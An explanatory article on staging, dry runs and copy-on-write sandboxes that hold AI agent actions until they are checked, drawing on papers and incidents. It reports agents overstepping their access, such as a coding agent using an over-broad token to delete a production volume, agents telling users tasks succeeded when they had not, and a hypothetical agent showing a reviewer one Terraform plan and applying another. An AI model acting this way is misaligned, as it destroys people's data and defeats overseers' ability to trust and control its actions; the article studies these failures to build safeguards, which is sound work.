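# Staged and transactional execution of AI agent actions

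## What does it mean to stage an agent's actions, and why do it?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software it can operate. During a task, it may edit files, query a database, send messages or spend money. Staged execution keeps the agent's changes provisional until they pass a check. File edits go to a copy, database changes stay in a transaction that other users cannot yet see, and outgoing messages and payments wait in a queue. If the changes pass, the system applies them, and otherwise it discards them. Transactional execution also requires that changes that belong together succeed or fail together. Both ideas come from database engineering and are decades older than language models.

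A model on its own only produces text. The program around it, which Anthropic calls the agent harness in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, runs the model's requests to use tools and returns the replies. Each request is a tool call, and the recorded sequence of calls and replies is the trace. Some calls only read data, while others change something outside the model. *LedgerAgent* (2026) calls the second kind environment-changing tool calls, and its examples include updating an order and issuing a refund. The change itself is the effect. Anthropic illustrates the difference between the trace and the effect with a flight booking. The trace may end with the agent saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

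Suppose a customer asks an online shop's AI customer service agent for an $80 refund on order 5127. The agent makes four calls. It changes the order's row in the shop's database from "paid" to "refunded", writes a log file about the refund, asks a payment provider to return the $80, and emails the customer that the money is on its way. The trace now contains a request and a reply for each call, but the actual effects may not match them.

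### Where the trace and the effects part

A tool's reply is usually short, so a call can succeed and return an accurate reply that doesn't list everything it changed. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) includes instructions for reviewing each write an agent makes, which warn that a tool may return only the word "success", omit fields it saved, or omit side effects that changed other fields.

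The best-known recent case is a deletion in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, a coding agent working in a staging environment hit a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it with an access token that turned out to have very broad permissions. One call to Railway, the company's cloud provider, deleted a storage volume. The call named only that volume, but the deletion cascaded to the backups. Techzine, drawing on the founder's account, reported that months of data could not be fully recovered. But Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, said that the cascade had only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway had since restored all the customer's data.

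Abdelwahab also explains why nobody could stop the deletion once the agent had requested it. Railway's dashboard already held every volume deletion for 48 hours, during which a user could undo it, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since given the interface the same 48-hour delay, a simple form of staging.

Smaller surplus changes are harder to spot. A database trigger is a rule that makes further changes whenever a given table changes. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a trigger can add a notification that nobody approved while the requested update goes through normally.

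A call can also change less than the agent assumes. The AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* page records a July 2025 report by Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who was using Google's command-line coding agent to work on his files. The agent's command to create a folder failed, but the agent reportedly carried on as though the folder existed, and its later commands to move files into it overwrote all but one of them. Those commands would have been harmless if the folder had been created.

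*STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark that gives agents tasks with calendars, notes, reminders and email, found missing, incomplete or misdirected writes in 95.4% of failed runs. One run could count under several kinds of failure. The figure excludes runs that passed, so it doesn't measure how often agents fail this way overall.

The person in charge often reads only the agent's closing message, not the trace, and that message can be wrong even when the trace is right. *HINTBench* (2026) gives the example of an upload tool that reports three files saved and two failed, after which the agent tells the user that all five were saved. Banerjee, in *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, describes a starker case from customer service, in which the agent announces a refund but the invoice stays open and the trace contains no refund call. Even reports without false claims leave out a lot. *What Coding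 Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) tested coding agents with questions about the state of their work. When the agents were asked directly, 93.6% of the answers were correct, compared with 52.0% when the answers were based only on the agents' reports. A model wrote the questions and did much of the grading, so the exact gap should be treated with some caution.

The remaining problem is that a sequence of actions can stop halfway. Suppose the refund agent has updated the order and written the log when the payment provider's service goes down. The trace accurately records every reply, including the error on the third call, but it doesn't correct the shop's database, which now lists a refund that the customer never received. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026) makes the same point with a holiday booking. If the flight falls through, the agent can cancel the hotel for a fee, but it cannot unsend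 the confirmation email. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier checkpoint would undo neither the hotel booking nor the email, because both exist outside that memory.

The failure may also happen after the action takes effect but before the agent receives the reply. For example, a payment provider issues a refund, the connection drops, and the trace shows a timeout. If the agent tries again, it may issue the refund twice.

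Mohammadi and colleagues measured the effect of such interruptions by running GPT-4.1 on 30 retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, with a 30% chance of a fault in every tool call. They chose that rate to stress the systems, not to estimate how often faults occur in ordinary use. A task counted as a clean success only if it left no residue, no duplicate effects and no unfinished repairs. Their transactional system, Atomix, achieved clean success on 57% of tasks. Replaying the task from a checkpoint achieved 53%, which is a tie at this sample size, so staging was not the only method that worked on this test. Without any transaction layer, and with five other recovery methods, clean success fell to between 0% and 7%.

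### The procedure

Staging lets an agent's command run but holds back its effects so that they can be inspected before they go live. Approval before each call doesn't allow this, because the reviewer sees only a request whose effects don't exist yet. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent looking into a checkout fault reads a setup note and runs a helper command that looks routine. The command appends data to a configuration file for SSH, the standard system for logging in to a machine remotely. A reviewer could not have seen this from the request, and without staging, inspecting the files afterwards would reveal the change only once it was live.

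The details differ from system to system, but the order of work is much the same.

1. Execute against held state. The agent makes its calls as usual, and the harness directs them to something disposable: a copy of the files, an open database transaction, a queue. In Cordon the agent's later reads go to the same held version, so that it can build on its own edits while everyone else sees the old files. A queued email produces no real reply, so Atomix hands the agent a substitute, an acknowledgment that the message is waiting.

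2. Collect the changes. Once the last call has finished, Atomix closes the transaction to further additions, a step its authors call sealing. The system then needs a list of what changed, and it should take that list from the held state itself. Zhang and colleagues insist on this for EffectMatch, their system for checking lasting changes, because an agent that supplies the evidence about its own work is only vouching for itself.

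3. Check them. A program or a person compares the list with what the task allowed. The standard may be a set of tests, a policy, or an exact list of approved changes. EffectMatch accepts a result as a success only when it has the complete list and the list equals the approved one.

4. Commit or abort. Chen and colleagues define the moment of commit as the point where an effect becomes lasting or visible outside, beyond what the system can roll back automatically. On commit, the held files and rows replace the real ones and the queue releases its contents. On abort, the system deletes the held changes and cancels whatever is in the queue.

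An abort can leave a misleading record. The database command ran inside the held transaction and returned success, and then the system rolled it back. Anyone who later reads only the calls and replies will think the change was kept, so staging can create the same mismatch it is meant to fix. The system should therefore also record whether the transaction was committed or aborted. EffectMatch saves each rejection where later processes must read it before they start dependent work, and Atomix returns the final outcome to the agent separately from the individual replies.

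Designs also differ on which calls belong to one transaction. Chen and colleagues include the whole delegated task, even when it runs over many turns, because they argue that some faults can't be seen at any smaller scale. For example, an agent reads server logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and posts the summary to a team channel. Each step is fine by itself, but together they leak the key. Mohammadi and colleagues prefer the smallest group of effects that must all take effect or not at all, which in practice is one phase of the agent's work. A larger transaction gives the check more to examine, but it also keeps changes waiting longer, while other people and programs may need the same records.

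Chen and colleagues tested their wide version, Cordon, on 45 workflows that each contained a risky effect. Without any defence, the agent carried out the risky effect in all 45. Stand-ins for existing defences, such as prompt guards, rules on single tools and sandboxes, stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The team built the stand-ins and wrote the workflows around risks that show up across a transaction, so the result is good evidence that Cordon works as designed, but much weaker evidence of how it would handle problems its designers had not thought of.

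### What databases promise, and Gray's three kinds of action

Database engineers say a transaction should guarantee four properties, known by their initials as ACID. Atomicity means that either all of a transaction's changes happen or none do. Consistency means that if the data obeys the system's rules before a transaction, it also obeys them afterward. Isolation means that other transactions cannot see or disturb a transaction's changes while it is under way. Durability means that once a transaction has committed, its changes survive a crash.

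*Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies this to agents in almost the same words. It defines a transaction as a bounded run of model steps and tool calls that commits only if it meets the task's conditions and breaks no rules. Otherwise, the system must roll back the run's intermediate effects or compensate for them. Allowing compensation is a large concession, because it may not restore the original state. Chen and colleagues are more direct about this limit and claim ACID-like behaviour only for local state that their system can restore.

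The reason to stage actions is that a computer cannot undo everything it does. Jim Gray made this point in 1981, writing about banks and airlines. *The Transaction Concept* sorts actions into three kinds. Unprotected actions, such as work on temporary files, need no undoing if the transaction aborts. Protected actions, such as ordinary database updates, can and must be undone if it aborts. Real actions, such as operating a cash dispenser or an airplane's wings, cannot be undone. Gray also counts committing a transaction as a real action.

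Gray therefore requires real actions to wait until commit. In the method he describes, when a program asks for a real action, the system only writes a description of it to a log. If the transaction aborts, the system never performs the logged actions. If it commits, the system performs them, using a number on each one to avoid repeating it when restarting after a crash.

Gray knew that some actions fit none of the three. A travel agent books flights, cars and rooms with separate companies, and each booking is a finished transaction for that company. If the customer cancels, the travel agent cannot abort the bookings and has to run new transactions to reverse them, which Gray calls compensating transactions. When no compensating transaction exists, he suggests the program might just send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

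### The refund, effect by effect

Updating the order row is a protected action, so it is safe to execute first and discard later. The agent can run the update inside an open transaction, the shop can look at the result, and the database can still restore the row to "paid".

The log file can be handled the same way if the agent writes to a copy. Gray would leave a scratch file unprotected, but staff will read this log, and if it survived an abort, it would record a refund that never took place. The harness's own trace, however, should survive an abort. Cordon, for instance, keeps an audit record of every aborted transaction.

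The payment has to wait because once the provider has returned the $80, the shop, like the travel agent, cannot reverse the transaction on its own authority. It can only try to charge the customer again. Mohammadi and colleagues likewise hold money transfers, emails and physical actions until commit. They optionally let payment calls run immediately if the service recognises a repeated request and carries it out only once. That exception looks unwise for a refund, since recognising repeats prevents a double payment but not a payment to the wrong person.

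The email also has to wait, because the agent can't even try to reverse it. A second email can correct the first, but the customer may already have read it.

So two of the four effects can happen in a disposable copy, while the other two, the payment and the email, must remain unsent requests until the check is over. Even then, the shop cannot guarantee that both succeed or both fail, because the payment provider and the mail server do not coordinate, and one may accept its request after the other has refused. The shop should therefore send the payment request first, and the email only after the provider has confirmed the payment.

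## What can a dry run show?

A dry run predicts what an action would do without making its effects last. People use the term for three procedures. A static check examines the text of a command, and sometimes the files it refers to, without running anything. To produce a plan, the system that would make the change reads the current state and lists the necessary steps. A rehearsal runs the command, either on a copy or in a database transaction that the system then rolls back.

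Suppose the refund agent types order number 5217 instead of 5127. A static check can confirm that the command has valid syntax and that the database has a table of orders. A plan can list order 5217 as the row that would change. A rehearsal changes the row provisionally, so it also shows any further changes made by triggers. But the command itself is valid, so none of the three exposes the mistake unless whoever reads the result knows which order the customer meant.

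### Checking a command before it runs

Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a static check on commands for the shell, the program that carries out typed instructions on most servers. The verifier uses the shell's own parser to find malformed syntax without executing the command, and it looks up whether the named program exists on the machine. It also compares the command's flags (options such as "-r" that modify what a program does) with a list extracted from the program's help text and manual. If it can't extract a list, it accepts the flags. Once it has stored a program's flags, the whole check typically takes under three milliseconds.

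The test set held 9,930 commands for 482 tools. The 1,986 valid commands came from a human-curated collection of examples. Althoubi made the rest by damaging commands in four ways, in equal numbers: a nonexistent program, broken syntax, an invalid long flag or an invalid short flag. The verifier caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. Every false alarm occurred because the flag list lacked flags that the programs accept.

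The parser and the program lookup raised no false alarms, and by themselves they caught half of all the errors. That catch rate is less impressive than it sounds, because Althoubi used the same parser and lookup to confirm that the damaged commands were invalid, so the verifier could hardly have missed them. Althoubi's test of real agent output covered only 42 shell commands, written by a Claude model. All 42 were valid, so the test couldn't show how many genuine mistakes the verifier would catch.

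False alarms would also make up a larger share of the verifier's alarms in use than they did in the test. In the test, 97.5% of its alarms were correct, but four-fifths of the commands were invalid. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands and 5% of them are invalid. The verifier would catch about 48 of the 50 invalid commands and flag 95 of the 950 valid ones, so about a third of its 143 alarms would be correct. If only 1% of the commands were invalid, about one alarm in eleven would be correct.

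Althoubi proposes letting only the exact tests block a command and turning doubts about flags into warnings that the agent can ignore. If an agent's errors divide among the four types as they did in the test, this would block about 25 of the 50 invalid commands and none of the valid ones. Ignoring one ambiguous type of flag also cuts false alarms from 10.0% to 7.0%. This didn't reduce the number of invalid commands caught in the test, but only because none of the damaged commands contained a flag of that type.

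Many invalid shell commands do little harm anyway, because the shell rejects them with an error that the agent can read. Code edits are more dangerous because the editing tool can make a change in the wrong place and still report success. For this part of the study, Althoubi took 640 edits to 224 Python files, specified the correct result of each in advance, and then moved or re-indented the surrounding code, as might happen if someone changed the file after the agent had read it.

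The outcome depended on how the edit identified its target. When edits used line numbers, adding or removing one line above the target caused them to corrupt 99.1% of the files without any error. Edits that named a function changed a different function of the same name 12.7% of the time, even in unaltered files. Edits that quoted the exact code to be replaced never changed the wrong code, but they were applied in only 17.6% of the trials with altered files. In the other trials they failed with an error, which an agent can recover from by rereading the file.

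Looser matching raises the success rate but also misplaces more edits. A matcher that accepted close resemblances applied 97.7% of single edits correctly and misplaced the other 2.3%, but it misplaced 39.3% of edits made up of several separate pieces. Althoubi's own tool accepts a close match only when it is clearly better than the runner-up, and otherwise refuses the edit. It misplaced one edit in 8,320 trials, but it applied only about half of the single edits to altered files. That seems a good tradeoff for an unattended agent, which can retry a refused edit but may never notice a misplaced one.

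### Terraform's plan

A static check can't find problems that depend on a remote system. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) gives the example of a cloud server template that has perfect syntax but refers to an outdated machine image. The template passes the static check but fails when the cloud provider tries to create the server.

The template in that example is for Terraform, a HashiCorp tool that creates and changes cloud resources such as servers, networks and databases. The user, or an agent, writes a configuration that describes what should exist. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform then reads the current state of the remote objects, compares it with the configuration, and proposes the actions that would make them match. The output lists each resource that Terraform would create, change or destroy, and ends with a count. This helps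 reviewers because a one-word edit to a configuration can require Terraform to destroy a database and build a new one, which isn't apparent from the edit alone.

Some values in a plan can't be filled in ahead of time. If the cloud provider assigns an ID to each new server, the ID isn't available until the server exists, so Terraform's plan shows "(known after apply)", where apply is the command that carries out the changes. HashiCorp's *References to Named Values* explains that any value Terraform calculates from an unknown value is also unknown, and that a lookup that depends on one has to wait until apply. A configuration that misuses an unknown value may therefore produce a plan with no errors and then fail during apply. By then, Terraform may have created other resources, which it doesn't remove automatically.

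HashiCorp is candid about how much a plan promises. HashiCorp's *Terraform Resource Instance Change Lifecycle* is written for developers of providers, the plug-ins that translate Terraform's actions into calls to a particular cloud. It describes planning as predicting the "approximate effect" of the later apply, and sets out how Terraform holds a provider to the prediction:

1. Before anyone approves the plan, the provider predicts what the resource will look like and marks the values it cannot know.

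2. During apply, once the resources it depends on are ready, the provider predicts again with the missing inputs filled in. Every value that was known the first time must be identical the second time.

3. The provider makes the change and returns the resource's new state. Every value known in the second prediction must be identical in the new state, and the remaining unknowns can take any value of the right type.

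If the two predictions disagree, Terraform can stop before it touches that resource. Terraform detects a mismatch in the last step only after the provider has called the cloud service, so the error comes too late to prevent it. Terraform also doesn't raise these errors for providers built with its original development kit, which HashiCorp exempts for historical reasons.

The plan's starting point can also be wrong. HashiCorp describes reading remote objects as a best effort, because some settings can be written but not read back, and a provider may not support a cloud service's newer features. If someone changed such a setting by hand, the plan would not show the change.

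### Kubernetes' dry run

Kubernetes is software that runs applications across a group of machines. Its users describe what they want as objects, which they send to a central server for storage. A user can mark a request as a dry run, and the server then processes it as usual but doesn't store the result. According to Kubernetes' *API Overview*, the server fills in default values, merges the change with the existing object, validates it and returns the object that it would have stored. This is closer to a live request than a Terraform plan is, because the trial request goes to the same server that would accept or refuse the live one.

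Processing a request can have side effects even if the server never stores the object. Before storing an object, the server passes the request through admission controllers, which can reject or modify it. Some of these are webhooks, outside services that the server calls over the network. A company might run a webhook that registers every new application in an inventory. If the server called it during a dry run, the inventory would list an application that doesn't exist.

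Kubernetes therefore rejects a dry run if the live request would trigger an admission controller with side effects that it doesn't suppress during dry runs. *KEP-576*, the design proposal for the feature, specifies this rule for webhooks. A webhook's developer must declare either that it has no side effects or that it suppresses them during dry runs, and in the second case must write the code that does so. The rule is sensible because an agent whose dry run is rejected at least knows that it has no prediction. But Kubernetes' guarantee that a dry run has no side effects depends on the declarations being true.

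The returned object also differs from the one a live request would produce. Random names, unique IDs and creation times will usually be different, and network addresses and anything an admission controller fills in may be too. A program that compares the two objects has to ignore those fields or it will report a difference every time.

A larger limit is that a dry run stops before the object is stored. Most of the work in Kubernetes begins after that, when other components detect the new object and start the programs it describes, so a dry run cannot show that a program crashes on starting. Kubernetes also handles each write to an object as a separate request, with no way to group several into a transaction. If an agent does a dry run of creating a namespace (a named section of the system) and then of putting an application in it, the second dry run will fail because the first didn't create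 the namespace. Terraform avoids this by planning the whole configuration together and using placeholders for what doesn't exist yet.

Kubernetes requires the same permissions for a dry run as for a live request, so an operator cannot let an agent test a change without also letting it make the change. If the agent is only supposed to do dry runs, something between the agent and the server has to block its live requests.

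### Running the command and discarding the result

A rehearsal shows more than a plan because the command actually runs and the system can list what the command changed. Later steps can also build on earlier ones, so the namespace in the Kubernetes example would exist when the application needed it. The rehearsal still cannot show effects outside the copy. The refund agent cannot rehearse a payment with the real payment provider, and a rehearsal with an emulated provider is accurate only where the emulator behaves like the real one.

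Althoubi argues that static checks have an advantage over running a command in a sandbox and rolling back on error, because they need no copy of the system and can refuse an ambiguous edit. If the sandboxed command makes an edit in the wrong place, it raises no error, so the edit isn't rolled back. This problem doesn't affect a system like EffectMatch, which checks the changes themselves and would reject a misplaced edit even if every command had reported success.

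### Valid commands that are wrong

Althoubi also says that the static check establishes whether an action can run as written, not whether it is the right action. In the PocketOS case, for example, the request was well formed, the volume existed and the access token allowed the call, so a check of those three things would have approved the deletion.

Jouini (2026), in *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, measured how often this happens with Terraform. The test used 186 plain-language requests for resources on Amazon's cloud. A model wrote a configuration for each request, which then went through Terraform's static check, its planning step and a set of written rules about what the request called for. Given one attempt per request, GPT-5.4 produced 158 configurations that passed the static check. Of these, 144 produced a plan, and 116 of those satisfied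 the rules. The other 28 plans, about one in five, did not match what the rules required.

That figure probably overstates how often the model misunderstood the request. In a separate run, Jouini let GPT-4o correct its work after each error, and 14 configurations still planned successfully but broke the rules. When Jouini showed the model the rules, 11 of the 14 passed. Those rules had required particular names, such as "example" for a storage bucket, that the requests never mentioned. Jouini traced the other three failures to mistakes in the rules themselves. So none of the 14 was clear evidence of a misunderstanding, and some of GPT-5.4's 28 failures may have had the same causes.

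Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in *IaC Generation with LLMs*, using an improved version of the benchmark that Jouini's test also derives from. After they gave the model reference information about Terraform, the share of configurations that were technically valid reached 75.3%, and the share that also met the stated intent reached 62.6%. Their rules may have had the same naming problem.

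Even so, the two studies show where the difficulty lies. Terraform can work out what a configuration would do, but someone has to specify the intended result, and that specification can be wrong or incomplete. A reviewer who knows the purpose of a change may notice a mistake in the plan that no rule covers.

### Tying the plan to the execution

Even after a reviewer approves a correct plan, a different one may be carried out. By default, Terraform's plan command produces what HashiCorp calls a speculative plan, a description with no commitment to carry it out. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that if the user then runs apply without naming a saved plan, Terraform computes a new one. Terraform normally asks the user to approve the new plan, but an option skips this step. An agent could show a reviewer a harmless plan, edit the configuration, and run apply with that option, and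 Terraform would carry out a plan that nobody had read. The same can happen without any edit if the cloud resources have changed since the review.

The remedy is to save the plan to a file and apply that file. Terraform then performs the saved operations and accepts no further planning options. It doesn't ask for confirmation, because it treats supplying the file as approval. This is a meaningful check only if whoever supplies the file has read it. An agent with the right credentials could save a plan and apply it before anyone reviews it, so the harness should withhold those credentials from the agent, show the saved plan to the reviewer, and apply the same file once the reviewer approves. It should also restrict access to the file, which can contain passwords in plain text.

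Kubernetes doesn't save a dry run for later use. The live request is a new request, and the server doesn't check that it matches the earlier one, so the harness has to keep the request that the reviewer saw and send exactly that. The harness can also include the version of the object that the dry run was based on, so that the server refuses the update if the object has changed since.

If the system discards the changes from a rehearsal and then asks the agent to do the task again, the agent may choose different commands, so the changes the reviewer approved may never take place. It is safer to commit the rehearsed changes themselves, which requires rehearsing on a copy of the files or data that can later replace the original.

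## How do copy-on-write file systems and forked sandboxes hold changes?

Copying a whole project for every rehearsal is slow and takes up disk space. Copy-on-write saves most of that time and space. The copy starts out sharing all its data with the original, and the system duplicates a file only when a program changes it. A forked sandbox applies the same idea to the memory of running programs, so an agent can continue a live session in several copies at once.

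### An overlay, step by step

Linux includes a copy-on-write file system named OverlayFS. Brown's *Overlay Filesystem*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes it as one directory tree laid over another. The overlay never writes to the lower layer, which holds the original files. The upper layer starts empty and receives every change. The agent works in a merged view of the two, which looks like an ordinary folder.

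1. When the agent reads a file, the overlay looks for the name in the upper layer first. If it finds nothing there, it supplies the file from the lower layer.

2. When the agent first opens a lower-layer file for writing, the overlay copies the file into the upper layer, with its owner, permissions and timestamps. The agent's write then changes the copy.

3. After that, every read or write of the same name goes to the copy. Programs outside the merged view still read the original.

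4. When the agent deletes a lower-layer file, the overlay puts a marker with the same name, a whiteout, in the upper layer. The merged view hides both the marker and the original.

5. When the agent creates a file, it exists only in the upper layer.

Suppose the online shop's website consists of 10,000 files that take up 200 MB. To fix a mistake in how the site calculates tax, an agent edits the 30 KB file checkout.py and the 2 KB file settings.ini, and deletes old_tax.py. The layers then look like this:

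| File | Lower layer | Upper layer | Merged view |
|---|---|---|---|
| checkout.py | old version | new version | new version |
| settings.ini | old version | new version | new version |
| old_tax.py | present | whiteout | absent |
| the other 9,997 files | present | nothing | lower-layer version |

The upper layer holds about 32 KB of file data and one marker, instead of a second 200 MB copy. The overlay copies whole files, so it copied all 30 KB of checkout.py even if the agent changed only one character. The merged view lists 9,999 files, and the real project still has all 10,000.

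A program can go through the upper layer and list the two modified files and one deleted file for the reviewer. Both versions of the edited files exist, so it can also show which lines changed. The reviewer can run the website from the merged view. The program should compare the contents and permissions of the two versions, not just list the files in the upper layer, because Brown notes that opening a file for writing copies it there even if nothing in the file then changes.

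To abort, the harness deletes the upper layer. To commit, it removes old_tax.py from the real project and replaces the other two files with their new versions. These are three separate operations, so a crash partway through could leave the website without old_tax.py but with the old checkout.py that still needs it. The harness should keep the upper layer until it has finished all three, so it can complete the commit after a restart.

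### One-way isolation

The method is older than AI agents. Liang, Venkatakrishnan and Sekar designed it in *Isolated program execution* (2003) for people who wanted to try a downloaded program without trusting it. Their Linux tool, Alcatraz, intercepted the program's file operations and redirected any changes to a "modification cache" that other programs could not see. When the program ended, the user got a summary of the modified files, could open them with ordinary software, and then committed or discarded the changes.

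Sun, Liang and colleagues (2005) followed with a fuller design in *One-way Isolation*, using a concept they credit to earlier researchers. Under one-way isolation, the untrusted program can read the real system, but its writes stay isolated. A virtual machine usually isolates in both directions, so the program may run in an environment unlike the user's own, and the user has no built-in way to bring the results back. Forbidding writes would make most complex programs fail, because they need to find the files they saved earlier. Redirecting writes lets them run normally. The 2003 tool could more than double a program's running time, but the 2005 version worked inside the operating system's kernel and typically added less than 10%.

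Sun and colleagues also found that a commit can go wrong if it only copies changed files back. If a program renames file a to b and then edits it, copying b into the real system leaves the old a in place, although the program's user no longer saw it. Their system therefore also keeps a condensed log of creations, deletions and renames. In an overlay, the whiteout over the old name serves the same purpose.

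When agents make the changes, it is important to cover the whole file system. Zhong, Liao and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files for *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). Of the incidents and demonstrated attacks whose scope was known, 42% involved harm outside the project folder. An overlay on the project folder alone would have missed those changes. Public reports overrepresent dramatic failures, so the 42% is not an estimate of how often agents stray outside the folder.

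YoloFS is a file system that stages an agent's changes until the user commits them. It also shows the agent the effects of each command and lets it return to an earlier snapshot. In 11 tasks where a command had a hidden destructive side effect, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the agent took the change to be part of the job, but the change was still staged, so the user could reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as they did without it (99%) and interrupted the user less.

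### BranchFS

OverlayFS has one writable layer and no command to commit it, which makes it awkward for an agent that tries several solutions at once and keeps one. Wang and Zheng (2026) call this pattern agentic exploration in *Fork, Explore, Commit*. Their file system, BranchFS, gives each attempt its own branch and has commit and abort built in. It runs as an ordinary program, so it needs no administrator rights.

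BranchFS gives each branch a folder for its changes, which works like an overlay's upper layer. To find a file, it looks in the current branch, then in each branch above it, and finally in the original files. If it finds a deletion marker (a tombstone) first, it reports that the file doesn't exist.

Creating a branch takes about the same time however large the project is, because BranchFS only creates an empty folder. Wang and Zheng measured 292 microseconds for a project of 100 files, 317 for 1,000 and 310 for 10,000, all far less than the time an agent waits for a single reply from its model.

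A commit has more to do:

1. BranchFS collects the branch's modified files and tombstones.

2. It applies the deletions to the parent, which is either another branch or the original files.

3. It copies the modified files into the parent.

4. It increases a counter on the parent, which makes every sibling branch invalid.

5. If a program still has a file from an invalid branch mapped into its memory, its next attempt to use that memory fails with an error signal.

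Committing or aborting takes longer the more the agent changed. In Wang and Zheng's tests, a commit took 0.32 milliseconds for 1 KB of changes, 0.51 for 100 KB and 2.1 for 1 MB. Aborting the same amounts took 0.32, 0.37 and 0.89 milliseconds. The 32 KB tax fix would therefore commit in about half a millisecond. Wang and Zheng describe commits as atomic, but they did not test what remains if the machine loses power between the deletions and the copying.

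Reading is slower than normal because requests pass through the BranchFS program. BranchFS read a large file at 1,655 MB per second, compared with 8,800 for the normal file system. A faster mode, which bypasses the program for unmodified files, reached 7,236 MB per second. Writing was slightly faster than normal, but only because BranchFS ignores requests to force staged data onto the disk until commit. A crash can therefore destroy staged work, but not the original files.

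When branches compete, BranchFS accepts only the first commit. Suppose three branches each try a different fix for the tax mistake, and one passes its tests and commits before the others. BranchFS then refuses the other two commits because the files those branches started from have changed. It also keeps the parent read-only while branches exist. Together, these two rules remove the need to merge.

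The fastest fix may not be the best one. BranchContext, Wang and Zheng's Python library for BranchFS, can instead let every branch finish, score the results and commit only the highest-scoring one. BranchFS still cannot combine two good results, such as one branch's fix to the tax calculation and another's fix to the receipt.

Branches can also have branches of their own. An agent might try three approaches to the tax problem and two variants of each. A variant's branch commits to its approach's branch, which commits to the project, so nothing reaches the real files until the outermost commit. A reviewer can leave the inner commits to the agent and approve only the outermost one.

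Deep nesting slows the reading of unmodified files, because the search for them has to pass through more layers. *TClone* (2026), which describes a system for copying live desktops, found that the first read of shared data in a 1 MB file took about 1.3 milliseconds without nesting and 5.7 milliseconds at a depth of 50. Nesting did not slow reads of files already copied into the branch. The delay hardly matters with two or three levels.

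BranchFS has gaps that matter more for staging than its speed. If a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) gives the full path of a file outside the branch, BranchFS follows it to the real file. An agent that writes through the link could then change that file without staging. BranchFS also separates hard links (two names for one file) when it copies the file, and it can't stage special files such as sockets.

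### The proposed branch() call

During an attempt, an agent also starts programs such as compilers, test runners and servers. If the harness aborts the branch but misses one of these programs, the program may keep running and interfere with the next attempt. Linux can stop a group of processes together, but a process can leave its group. Stronger mechanisms exist, but a harness that combines them has to do so in several steps, and it can miss a process that starts between steps.

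Wang and Zheng propose branch(), a new system call (a request that a program makes to the kernel) with three operations. Create starts several processes at once, each with its own branch of the files. Commit checks that no sibling has already committed, then applies the file changes and terminates the siblings. The process that commits can take over the parent's process ID, so that the parent appears as one continuous process to whatever started it. Abort discards the branch's changes and ends its process. If every branch aborts, the parent resumes.

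Optional settings would also branch the processes' memory and stop siblings from sending each other signals. Wang and Zheng concede that programs could implement some of this without the kernel, including the rule that the first commit wins. They argue for kernel support because it would set everything up in one step, branch memory and reliably end every process. They have not yet implemented branch(), so its overhead is unmeasured, and the timings above are all for BranchFS.

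In their example program, each process calls commit as soon as its attempt succeeds. This suits a search for a working solution, but if a reviewer has to approve the changes, it would let the agent commit them without approval. BranchFS also accepts commit commands through a control file inside the file system. A harness that stages changes for review should prevent the agent from using either the commit call or the control file.

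### Why restoring the files is not enough

Suppose the agent changes the tax rate in settings.ini from 20% to 25% and restarts a test copy of the website, which reads the rate into memory. The harness then aborts the change, which restores the file to 20%, but the running website still charges 25%. If the agent now tests a different fix, it may blame the new code for a wrong price that came from the old attempt.

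Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, explain that restoring only the files leaves running programs with data in memory that no longer matches the disk, while restoring only the programs leaves them using files that have changed since the programs' state was saved. Even if a system saves both, they can mismatch if it saves them at different moments or lets a program resume before its files are restored.

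DeltaBox saves files and running programs together between an agent's actions. For the files, it freezes the current upper layer and adds a new one on top, so it can go back by switching layers. For the programs, it keeps a frozen copy of the process and starts a new one from it. To restore a checkpoint, it switches the files first and then resumes the program. In tests with recorded coding tasks, this took 1.86 milliseconds on average, compared with 14.2 seconds for copying the original files back, restarting the agent and repeating its earlier actions. *Planarian* (2026) similarly pairs a checkpoint of the whole process tree with a snapshot of the file system.

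Wang and Zheng argue that most current agents keep their progress in files, so branching the files covers most uses. After an abort, a harness can also stop all programs in the sandbox and restart them from the restored files. Restarting takes seconds for a small website, but some engineering programs need minutes to load their data.

### TimeTravelContainer

*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses chip design software, an extreme case, to test a sandbox that can fork while its programs are running. A fork is a second copy of the sandbox that continues from the same moment, with the same processes, memory, files and internal network connections. The agent can try a different change in each copy.

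Linux programs can already fork themselves, but the fork copies only one thread, so a complex tool with many threads would crash or hang. TimeTravelContainer avoids this problem by building on gVisor, a Google sandbox that reproduces the Linux kernel's functions in an ordinary program. That program holds the records of every process and open file, so TimeTravelContainer can duplicate them without administrator rights or changes to the real kernel, whereas DeltaBox needs its own kernel module.

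Memory works much like an overlay, but in 4 KB blocks. At the fork, TimeTravelContainer makes every block read-only and lets both copies share it. When one copy first tries to write to a block, the processor interrupts it, and TimeTravelContainer gives the copy a private duplicate of the block to write to instead. Each copy also gets its own version of a file when it first writes to that file.

Guo and colleagues first measured how long it takes to get a second working copy of a session in Innovus, a chip layout program. The usual method saves the session to disk, starts Innovus again and loads the saved data. For the smaller of two chip designs, this took 86.5 seconds and a fork took 1.03 seconds, 84 times as fast. For the larger design, the times were 185.7 and 3.01 seconds. The researchers say fork time is largely independent of how much memory the session uses, but two designs are too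 few to establish this, and the fork took about three times as long for the 8.8 GB session as for the 5.0 GB one.

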